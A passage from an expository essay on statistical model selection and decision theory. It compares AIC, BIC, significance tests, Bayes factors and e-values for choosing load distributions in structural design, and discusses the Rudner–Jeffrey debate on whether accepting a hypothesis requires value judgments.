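| Test | Candidates | Most probable combination | Combination chosen for predicting speed |
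|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All nine | The true one | The true one |
| 2 | True force model removed | Oscillating force with linear decay, probability 0.56 | Simple exponential decay, probability 0.44 |
| 3 | True spring and force models removed | Cubic spring, oscillating force | The same |

In the second test, seven measurements of the force were not enough to distinguish the two remaining force models. The more probable combination gave almost no probability to the true highest speed, while the other included it in the tail of its prediction. The rule chose the less probable combination because it picks the model whose prediction is closest to the mixture of all the candidates, and the divergence from the mixture was 0.62 for that combination and 1.64 for the more probable one. One simulated system is weak evidence that the rule generally predicts better. In the third test, every combination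 gave the true speed a very low probability, and so did their average. Terejanu and colleagues conclude that the only solution in such a case is to come up with more models.

Both methods come part of the way towards a full decision analysis.

| Method | What the user supplies | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | Nothing | Log score on data like those observed |
| BIC | Nothing | Zero-one loss for naming the true model |
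| FIC | A focus and a wide model | Squared error in the focus |
| Predictive selection | A quantity of interest and prior probabilities | Log score for that quantity |
| Expected loss | The acts, their costs and prior probabilities | The cost of the act |

The remaining step matters most to a designer when errors in one direction are much worse than errors in the other. In the flood simulations of Landwehr and colleagues, even a perfectly accurate FIC would have favoured the Gumbel, which underestimated the 1% flood in 91% of records. FIC can use losses other than squared error, and the software that Claeskens and Hjort describe accepts them. An engineer who supplied the costs of building too high and too low would already have done most of a decision analysis.

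### Choosing a criterion by its errors

A stated loss can also help an analyst choose between the criteria. People usually compare selection methods by how often they find the true model, but Karhunen points out that no method is best by this measure in every case. A strict method such as BIC does well when there are no real effects to find, and a permissive one such as the Lasso, which shrinks weak coefficients to zero, does well when there are many.

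Karhunen measures each method by p, the chance of detecting a real effect; by 1 − q, where q is the chance of including a false one; and by p(1 − q), the chance of finding the real effect and nothing else. The study's two loss functions are weighted sums of these measures, with weights that come from the researcher's payoffs. Karhunen estimates p and q by simulation for nine algorithms, in ordinary regression and in logistic regression, where the outcome is yes or no.

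An example with 100 observations and a real effect 2.5 times its standard error shows how the payoffs determine the choice.

| Method | Chance of finding a real effect | Chance of reporting a false one | Chance of finding only the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| BIC | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Report nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If half of searches have a real effect to find, AIC has higher expected utility than BIC or reporting nothing as long as a false report is less than 1.8 times as bad as a missed effect. BIC is best from there up to about 20 times, and beyond that reporting nothing is best. If only one search in ten has a real effect to find, AIC is better than BIC only when a missed effect is more than about five times as bad as a false report.

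This matches Karhunen's advice that researchers who want to avoid false positives should use BIC or BICc, or report nothing. AIC was never the best of the nine algorithms, so the range in which it does best here may disappear when more methods are compared. The advice is about choosing variables in a regression, where a false positive is an extra variable, and it doesn't apply to the normal and the Gumbel, for which AIC and BIC give the same answer.

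Karhunen (2024), in *A comparison of model choice strategies for logistic regression*, found that BIC, BICc or the Lasso seemed best with moderate samples and small to moderate effects. The choice also depended on the sample size and on how the user weighed missed effects against false ones. Because no set of simulations covers every kind of data, Karhunen suggests that researchers whose data differ from those simulated run their own simulations and calculate the loss.

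## Hypothesis tests, Bayes factors and the question of truth

Engineers tested models for significance long before AIC and BIC existed, and a test of fit is still a common way to justify a load distribution. A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, for example that the mean load is still the 100 units given in a code of practice. The analyst measures how far the data depart from the null hypothesis and calculates the p-value, the probability of a departure at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 5%. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, which has a probability equal to the level of the test, and failing to reject a false one is a Type II error.

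### Tests between nested models

Two models are nested if the smaller is a special case of the larger. For example, a normal model with its mean fixed at 100 is nested in one with a free mean. Freeing the mean can only raise the likelihood, so the analyst has to judge whether the rise is more than chance would produce. Sutherland, Hare and colleagues (2023), in *Practical advice on variable selection and reporting using Akaike information criterion*, explain the usual test, whose statistic is twice the rise in the log-likelihood. If the smaller model is true and the sample is large, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution and, with one extra parameter, exceeds 3.84 in 5% of samples. For the 25 lifetime maxima that averaged 107.84, the statistic is 1.96² = 3.84, so the p-value is 0.05.

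The normal and the Gumbel are not nested, because no choice of mean and standard deviation turns one into the other. An engineer can test the Gumbel within the generalized extreme value family by testing whether the shape parameter is zero, but the normal lies outside that family. Engineers usually test the fit of each distribution separately.

### Why short records reject neither tail

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures fit by the largest gap between the model's cumulative probability at a load and the fraction of recorded loads below it. With 25 records and known parameters, the test rejects a model at the 5% level if this gap exceeds 0.264. In the load example, the largest gap between the normal and Gumbel cumulative probabilities is only 0.071, at a load of about 101, in the middle of both distributions. At 165.1, where the design depends on the model, the gap is 0.008.

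A test aimed at the tail, using only the largest of the 25 loads, does a little better. The engineer rejects the normal if this load exceeds 157.4. This happens in 5% of samples if the normal is true and in 30% if the Gumbel is true, so the test misses the heavy tail in 70% of samples. The engineer can also reject the Gumbel if the largest load is below 124.1. This happens in 5% of samples if the Gumbel is true and in 4.8% if the normal is true, so the test cannot detect a light tail. Using both tests, the engineer rejects neither model in 90% of samples if the normal is true and in 65% if the Gumbel is true.

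### Why long records reject every model

The gap needed for rejection shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. It reaches 0.071 at about 370 records, and beyond that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test usually rejects whichever of the two models is false. If the loads instead follow a lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the largest gap is 0.039 from the normal and 0.031 from the Gumbel. With 2,000 records, a gap of 0.030 is enough to reject a model, so the test is more likely than not to reject each one. Designing with the Gumbel would still cost only 4.5 units more than designing with the lognormal, out of about 190.

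Kadane and Dickey make the same complaint about econometric models, nearly all of which are known to be false before anyone collects data. Tests rarely reject such a model when the sample is small and nearly always reject it when the sample is large enough, so the result depends more on sample size than on how wrong the model is. Kadane and Dickey add that replacing an exact hypothesis with a narrow range does not help, since a mean between 9.95 and 10.05 is usually almost as hard to believe as a mean of exactly 10.

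Gelman and Rubin's *Avoiding Model Selection in Bayesian Social Research* (1995) discusses an extreme case, a table of 113,556 observations of social mobility in 16 countries. A chi-squared test rejected every proposed model except the one with a parameter for each cell, which reproduces the table exactly. One of the rejected models accounted for 99.7% of the variation that could be explained.

### The loss ratio behind a test level

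A test level also implies how bad one error is compared with the other. Suppose that the mean load is either still 100 or has risen to 108, and that the average of 25 recorded maxima has a standard error of 4. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects 100 if the average is more than 1.645 standard errors above it, or above about 106.6. An average at this threshold is 3.6 times as probable if the mean is 108 as if it is 100. An engineer with equal prior probabilities who minimizes expected loss would therefore use this threshold only if wrongly rejecting 100 were 3.6 times as bad as wrongly keeping it.

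With more records, the same 5% level implies a very different ratio.

| Recorded maxima | What a 5% level implies about the two errors | Level that would treat them as equally bad |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Wrongly rejecting 100 is 3.6 times as bad | 16% |
| 100 | Wrongly keeping 100 is 4.1 times as bad | 2.3% |
| 400 | Wrongly keeping 100 is 150 million times as bad | 0.003% |

The structure and its costs are the same in every row, so an engineer with fixed losses should lower the significance level as records accumulate. Kadane and Dickey acknowledge that a purist would set the level by considering the test's power, the chance of rejecting a false null hypothesis. They reply that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how to do this, and that most practitioners automatically use 0.05 or 0.01.

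### AIC and BIC as tests

AIC and BIC also work as tests when they compare nested models. AIC's penalty is 2 per parameter, so it prefers a model with one extra parameter if the likelihood-ratio statistic exceeds 2, which has a probability of 0.157 if the smaller model is true. With five extra parameters, the statistic must exceed 10, which corresponds to a level of about 0.075. BIC's penalty is log n per parameter, so its level depends on the sample size. For one extra parameter, *Sensitivity and Specificity of Information Criteria*, by Dziak, Coffman and colleagues, gives a level of 0.13 for 10 observations, 0.032 for 100 and 0.0086 for 1,000.

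Sutherland and colleagues illustrate how AIC differs from a 5% test with a simulated regression on 200 observations, in which four of the six variables had a real effect. The model with the lowest AIC kept all four, including two with p-values of 0.067 and 0.154 that a 5% test would have dropped. It left out the two useless variables, whose p-values were 0.262 and 0.581. However, AIC's more lenient level also lets in some useless variables. In 1,000 simulated data sets, AIC ranked a model with a single useless variable above a model with no variables 13.8% of the time.

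Dziak and colleagues compare choosing a criterion to choosing a cut-off for a medical test. A low cut-off detects more disease but causes more false alarms, and the best cut-off depends on how common the disease is and how much harm each error does. They conclude that no criterion can be best for all problems, just as no test level can.

Both criteria can still lead to a different choice from one based on whether a variable is worth its cost. Suppose, as in the earlier regression example, that a variable explains 6 units of variance and costs the equivalent of 10 units to measure, and that the other variables leave 400 unexplained. The variable adds about 6n to the explained sum of squares. The table compares this with the amount each rule requires.

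| Records | Sum of squares explained | Required by a 5% test | Required by BIC | Required to repay the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 1,540 | 1,840 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 1,540 | 2,760 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 60,000 | 1,540 | 3,680 | 100,000 |

The test and BIC both switch to including the variable as the records accumulate, although it is never worth its cost. Kadane and Dickey show that this happens because the threshold for inclusion stays constant for a test and grows like log n for a Bayes factor, but grows like n for a decision with a fixed cost per prediction.

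### Posterior odds and the ratio of losses

For a choice between two hypotheses, Kadane and Dickey begin with the simplest set of losses. Accepting a hypothesis H when it is false has a loss L₁, rejecting it when it is true has a loss L₂, and a correct choice has no loss. Accepting H then minimizes expected loss if

posterior odds of H ≥ L₁/L₂.

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the Bayes factor, so the rule is also a threshold on the Bayes factor:

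Bayes factor ≥ L₁/(L₂ × prior odds).

In the load example, if H is the normal model, the losses are the two regrets and the threshold is 2.08, the value the engineer already used.

This makes the Bayes factor look like the ideal summary of the data. One analyst could publish it, and each reader could compare it with a threshold based on the reader's own losses and prior odds. Kadane and Dickey prove that this works only under a restrictive condition. Let θ be the unknown parameter, and let V(θ) be the utility of accepting H minus the utility of rejecting it when θ is the true value. Accepting H is the better act if

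posterior odds of H ≥ −(average of V if H is false)/(average of V if H is true).

Each average is taken over the values of θ that are still possible, weighted by current beliefs. Data change those beliefs, so they generally change the right-hand side as well as the left. By the theorem, the average of V within a hypothesis is the same for all beliefs only if V is constant within that hypothesis. To prove this, suppose V is higher at θ₁ than at θ₂. Then somebody whose beliefs are concentrated near θ₁ gets a higher average than somebody whose beliefs are concentrated near θ₂. The two need different thresholds, and neither can decide what to do from the Bayes factor alone.

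The condition holds for the normal and the Gumbel with known parameters, because each hypothesis then contains a single state. It fails when the question is whether the mean load has changed. Suppose the loads are normal with a standard deviation of 20, the structure has a capacity of 165.1, and an overload costs 10,000 units. The engineer can leave the structure alone or pay 20 units to raise its capacity by 20.

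| True mean load | Expected overload cost if left alone | Expected overload cost if strengthened | Net gain from strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.7 | 0.1 | −14.4 |
| 102 | 8.0 | 0.2 | −12.1 |
| 120 | 120.7 | 5.7 | 95.0 |

Suppose the posterior odds are 4 to 1 that the mean is still exactly 100. If the only serious alternative is a mean near 102, strengthening loses money whichever hypothesis is true. If the alternative is a mean near 120, strengthening has an expected gain of 0.2 × 95.0 − 0.8 × 14.4 = 7.5 units. The odds are the same in both cases, but the best decisions are opposite because wrongly accepting a mean of 100 is harmless in the first case and expensive in the second. Kadane and Dickey think this difference matters for almost every practical purpose.

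They also tried starting from the decision and defining H as the set of values for which one act is better. In this example, H would be every mean below about 107.7, the values for which strengthening is better. Whether H is true is then worth asking, but V still varies within each hypothesis. When the choice was between assuming a parameter's value and estimating it with squared-error loss, the resulting hypothesis even depended on the data. They concluded that they had to give up either classical hypothesis testing or Bayesian decision theory, and they gave up testing.

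### What a test can do without a prior

This argument leaves out one advantage of significance tests, that their error rate does not depend on anyone's prior. If the normal model is true, the test based on the largest of 25 loads wrongly rejects it in 5% of samples, whatever the engineer believed beforehand. This is useful to a regulator who reviews designs from many firms, each of which might prefer a convenient prior. But the 5% rate applies only when the normal model is true, and the regulator cannot infer from it how often that is the case among the designs under review.

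The other advantage is that a test can reveal that no candidate is adequate. Suppose three lifetime maxima are recorded, and each is 200. These data are about 500 million times as likely under the Gumbel as under the normal, so the posterior probability of the Gumbel is almost exactly 1. But under the Gumbel, the probability that three loads would all reach 200 is less than one in a billion. Minimising expected loss with these two candidates would give a capacity of 191.8, which is less than every recorded load. The engineer could add "develop another model" to the list of acts, but its benefit depends on states that neither candidate describes, and the posterior gives those states no probability.

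The statistician George Box made this the centre of his defence of tests. Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, divides inference into estimation, which assumes a model and learns its parameters, and criticism, which compares the model with the data. Box holds that Bayes' theorem completely solves the problem of estimation, but that the posterior distribution contains no information about whether the model is adequate. For that, the analyst needs the predictive distribution, which gives the probability of every possible data set before any data arrive:

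p(y) = ∫ p(y|θ) p(θ) dθ.

A data set that is very improbable compared with others that could have occurred is evidence against the model.

In Box's example, an investigator plans ten trials, and the prior for the success rate has a mean of 0.2 and carries as much weight as 20 earlier trials. Three successes would have a predictive probability of 0.17 and would raise no doubts. Eight successes would give a posterior mean of (4 + 8)/(20 + 10) = 0.4, which looks unremarkable. But the predictive probability of eight or more successes is only 0.0013, which suggests that either the prior or the assumption of independent trials is wrong.

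Gelman and Rubin recommend a related check that can be matched to the purpose of the analysis. The analyst fits the model, uses it to simulate many replicate data sets, and compares them with the real data on the features that matter. An engineer setting a capacity might compare the largest load in each. This makes the test much more relevant to the decision, but with a record as short as 25 loads, a model that passes may still have the wrong tail.

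### Tests for losses that are set later

Ordinary tests also assume that the loss is fixed before the data arrive. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2022) starts by expressing the level of a test in terms of losses. Suppose a decision maker will tolerate an expected loss of ℓ if the null hypothesis is true, and wrongly rejecting it would incur a loss of 20ℓ. The highest tolerable chance of a wrong rejection is then 1 in 20, the 5% level.

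The difficulty begins when there are more than two actions. In Grünwald's example, a health authority can do nothing, or vaccinate everyone over 60, everyone over 40, or the whole population. If the vaccine does not work well enough, the last three actions lose 20ℓ, 100ℓ and 500ℓ. It seems natural to take the most drastic action whose loss, multiplied by the p-value, is no more than ℓ. The authority would then choose the first of these actions for p-values from 0.01 to 0.05, the second for p-values from 0.002 to 0.01, and the third below that. If the null hypothesis is true, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the expected loss is

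0.04 × 20ℓ + 0.008 × 100ℓ + 0.002 × 500ℓ = 2.6ℓ.

This is well over the limit of ℓ, and adding more actions can make it grow without bound. The same can happen with only two actions if the options depend on the result, as they would if officials proposed drastic measures only after seeing strong evidence.

Grünwald replaces the p-value with an e-value, a non-negative statistic S whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. To keep the average loss under the null hypothesis to at most ℓ, one takes the most drastic action whose loss is at most Sℓ. This works for any number of actions, and whenever someone sets the losses, because the average of Sℓ under the null hypothesis is at most ℓ.

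The likelihood ratio of one fully specified model to another is an e-value. In the load example, with the normal as the null hypothesis, a recorded maximum of 160 gives an e-value of 3.4 in favour of the Gumbel. Three such maxima give about 39. An engineer could then act on the Gumbel if the loss from doing so wrongly were at most 39ℓ, and could use the same e-value ten years later for another structure with different losses.

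The guarantee makes rejection harder. When a mean load of 100 is tested against 108, an e-value of 20 requires the average of the 25 maxima to be 2.5 standard errors above 100, while the ordinary test requires 1.645. If the mean has risen to 108, the e-value reaches 20 in 31% of samples, and the ordinary test rejects in 64%. Grünwald shows that any ordinary test can be expressed as an e-value that equals either 0 or 20, which restores the power. But that e-value never rises above 20, so even very strong evidence could not justify the more drastic actions. Researchers began to develop e-values systematically only in 2019, and for many standard problems nobody has yet found a good one.

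An e-value limits the loss only when the null hypothesis is true, so it is well suited to protecting a default, such as a code's standard distribution. An engineer with no reason to protect the normal distribution more than the Gumbel still has to weigh both errors.

### Rudner's argument that acceptance requires values

Philosophers have had a parallel dispute about whether scientists should weigh the costs of error at all. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that they have to:

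1. Scientists, as part of their work as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. Accepting a hypothesis therefore involves deciding that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their work as scientists.

In Rudner's example, we would require a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Choosing a significance level is the same kind of judgment, and Rudner quotes a passage from a statistics textbook acknowledging that there is nothing sacred about the usual levels.

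Many people would grant premises 2 and 4, so the argument depends mostly on premise 1. Critics had objected that a scientist only needs to report how probable a hypothesis is and can leave acceptance to others. Rudner replies that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which raises the same question.

### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agrees that accepting a hypothesis would require weighing how serious a mistake would be, and uses this to argue that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose that tests on a sample make it probable, but not certain, that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. The evidence might be strong enough to inject the vaccine into pet monkeys, but not into children. The hypothesis is not tied to either use, so there is no single answer to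 how serious a mistake would be. Accepting it may endanger the children, and rejecting it may deprive the monkeys of a vaccine that was good enough for them. Applying the strictest standard to every use could wrongly reject the hypothesis for the less demanding ones.

Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should either supply a probability, which the physician and the veterinarian can combine with their own utilities, or make a separate decision for each use. Jeffrey acknowledges that the proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, that it would be hard to carry out, and that it doesn't resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. Jeffrey also counts Rudner's regress among the most serious problems, but answers that scientists have no more need to accept hypotheses about probabilities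 than any other kind.

Jeffrey's answer to the regress seems right, since an engineer can act on a probability of 0.6 without first accepting a further hypothesis that 0.6 is correct. But that figure depends on the engineer's earlier choices to consider only two candidates and give them equal prior probabilities, and someone could have chosen differently because of what was at stake. Rudner is therefore right that reporting a probability does not remove every judgment from the scientist's work.

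### An engineer who must specify one distribution

Jeffrey's account fits the designer of a single pier well. The designer has one use in mind and can make a separate decision for it, without accepting either distribution as true. The designer can use the Gumbel to set a capacity while thinking the normal is more probable, and can still use the normal for another purpose.

A committee that must write one distribution into a code of practice faces the situation Rudner described. Suppose the code covers permanent structures, for which an overload costs 10,000, and temporary platforms, for which it costs 2,000. At probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, specifying the normal costs an extra 4.9 units for each permanent structure, and specifying the Gumbel costs an extra 1.4 for each platform. The committee should specify the Gumbel unless there are more than 3.5 platforms for every permanent structure.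 Either choice favours one group of users, so the committee can't avoid weighing the errors.

Publishing both distributions with their probabilities, as Jeffrey recommends, would avoid the extra cost for both groups. Box similarly advises statisticians to present the plausible alternatives to their scientific colleagues, and says they usually need not choose among them. But every user would then have to do a decision analysis, and small firms may not have the time or skill. A code could also specify a different distribution for each class of structure, which would follow Jeffrey in making a separate decision for each use.

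Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. The defence relies partly on the form in which advisers have to communicate their results, and partly on the difference between private and public decisions. An engineer reporting on a load can therefore leave out the losses if the recipient can use two distributions and their probabilities, but has to consider them if the form has space for only one distribution.

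### Adequate for which purpose?

Raftery's *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research* (1995) proposed BIC to address problems with significance tests. In large samples the tests reject almost every null hypothesis, and p-values lose their usual meaning once a researcher has picked a model from a large set. Like Draper, Raftery also warned against relying on one model when several seem reasonable.

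Gelman and Rubin agreed about the troubles but not the remedy. They objected that BIC is supposed to select a model that is adequate for particular purposes without considering those purposes, which is impossible. Their main example is the mobility table. The simplified model assumes that movement between any two social classes is symmetrical, after allowing for the sizes of the classes. For broad predictions across all the countries, its errors are tiny compared with ordinary random variation, so a sociologist can reasonably use it even though it doesn't fit exactly. Someone who wants to know how individual countries depart from the common pattern needs a more complicated model, because the simplified one leaves out those departures. BIC is the same for both researchers because it depends on the data and not on what they want to use the model for.

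They also give an example in which 100,000 observations with a standard deviation of 1 have an average of 0.01. A test rejects the hypothesis that the true mean is zero, with a p-value of 0.0016. BIC gives a probability of 0.68 that the mean is exactly zero, because it implies a very vague prior for any other value. Most people would find the ordinary 95% interval, from 0.004 to 0.016, more useful than either result, because they can see whether an effect of that size would matter.

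The philosopher Wendy Parker has turned this attitude into a general account of how to judge models. Her *Model Evaluation* (2020) calls a model adequate for a purpose in a given type of use if using it that way is very likely to achieve the purpose. Adequacy depends on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as on how well the model represents its target. An accurate model can be inadequate if it is too complicated for its users to understand, or if it amplifies errors in its input measurements. The two-mass model of the laboratory rig could be inadequate for someone who lacks the data to fit it.

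Adequacy is a pass-or-fail standard, while expected loss ranks models by the loss expected from using them. If the purpose is to keep the chance of overload below 1 in 100, both load models are adequate, because the chance is at most 0.0086, even if the engineer uses the normal when the Gumbel is true. If the limit is 1 in 500, only the Gumbel is certain to meet it, because its chance of overload is at most 0.0016. Even under the looser limit, the engineer has reason to prefer the Gumbel, since its expected cost is 4.9 units lower. Parker does allow for degrees of fitness when a purpose can be achieved to a greater or lesser extent.

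One objection to this view is that adequacy may be too hard to establish. Engineers usually can't test directly whether a model is adequate for predicting rare failures, and good results in easier conditions may be weak evidence that it is. Parker replies that evaluators can consider a less ambitious purpose, such as showing what might happen instead of what will. For example, when a load has a short record, engineers could use a heavy-tailed model to find out how a structure would fail, without trusting the model's probability of failure.

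A different objection is that adequacy for purpose can be a poor standard when the people who generate data are separate from those who use it. Wallis (2026) argues this in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, using an example from research on microbes. A hydrological service that publishes flood distributions for others to use has the same problem, which Jeffrey also described.

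### Truth and accuracy as aims in themselves

Some philosophers think that model selection should have the same aim for everyone. In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued that Akaike's theorem explains why scientists prefer simpler models, which are less prone to overfitting. On this account, the aim is predictive accuracy, which a scientist can pursue without knowing how anyone will use the predictions. Other philosophers hold that a scientist should report the posterior probability that each model is true and leave the losses to a later step.

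Both positions share the advantages of a built-in loss. They are useful to people whose purposes nobody can foresee, and they make it harder to pick a purpose that favours a preferred model.

Predictive accuracy can be measured in more than one way. In the load example, the log score favours the normal model, while the squared error of the predicted load doesn't distinguish between the two models. An engineer who asks for the more accurate model therefore has to say which errors matter, because the answer can depend on that choice even when the probabilities are the same.

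Sprenger (2009), in *Statistics between inductive logic and empirical science*, concludes that we can't rank methods of estimation by closeness to the truth in general, only by how adequate they are for a particular question. In Sprenger's example, a contestant sees ten random numbers between 0 and an unknown maximum and has to guess the maximum. Doubling the average of the numbers gives a guess that is right on average. Guessing the largest number seen makes the data most probable, but the guess is nearly always too low. If the prize falls with the square of the error, the largest number is a better guess than the doubled average, and a slightly increased version of it is better still. With a true maximum of 100, the typical error is about 18 for the doubled average, 12 for the largest number and 9 for the increased version. But if the contestant wins nothing for guessing too high, the largest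 number seen is the safest choice, because it can never exceed the maximum.

Parker's account is compatible with the general aim, since accurate representation can itself be a purpose. A physicist who wants to know why floods have heavy tails may not care what a flood wall costs. Expected loss also gives a practical reason for such research. The true distribution would lead to the best design whatever an overload costs, so knowing it has value for every user. In the load example, learning which model is true is worth at most 8.0 units to the designer of one structure, but up to 8,000 to a country that will build 1,000 similar structures. That could justify a research programme that no single designer would pay for.
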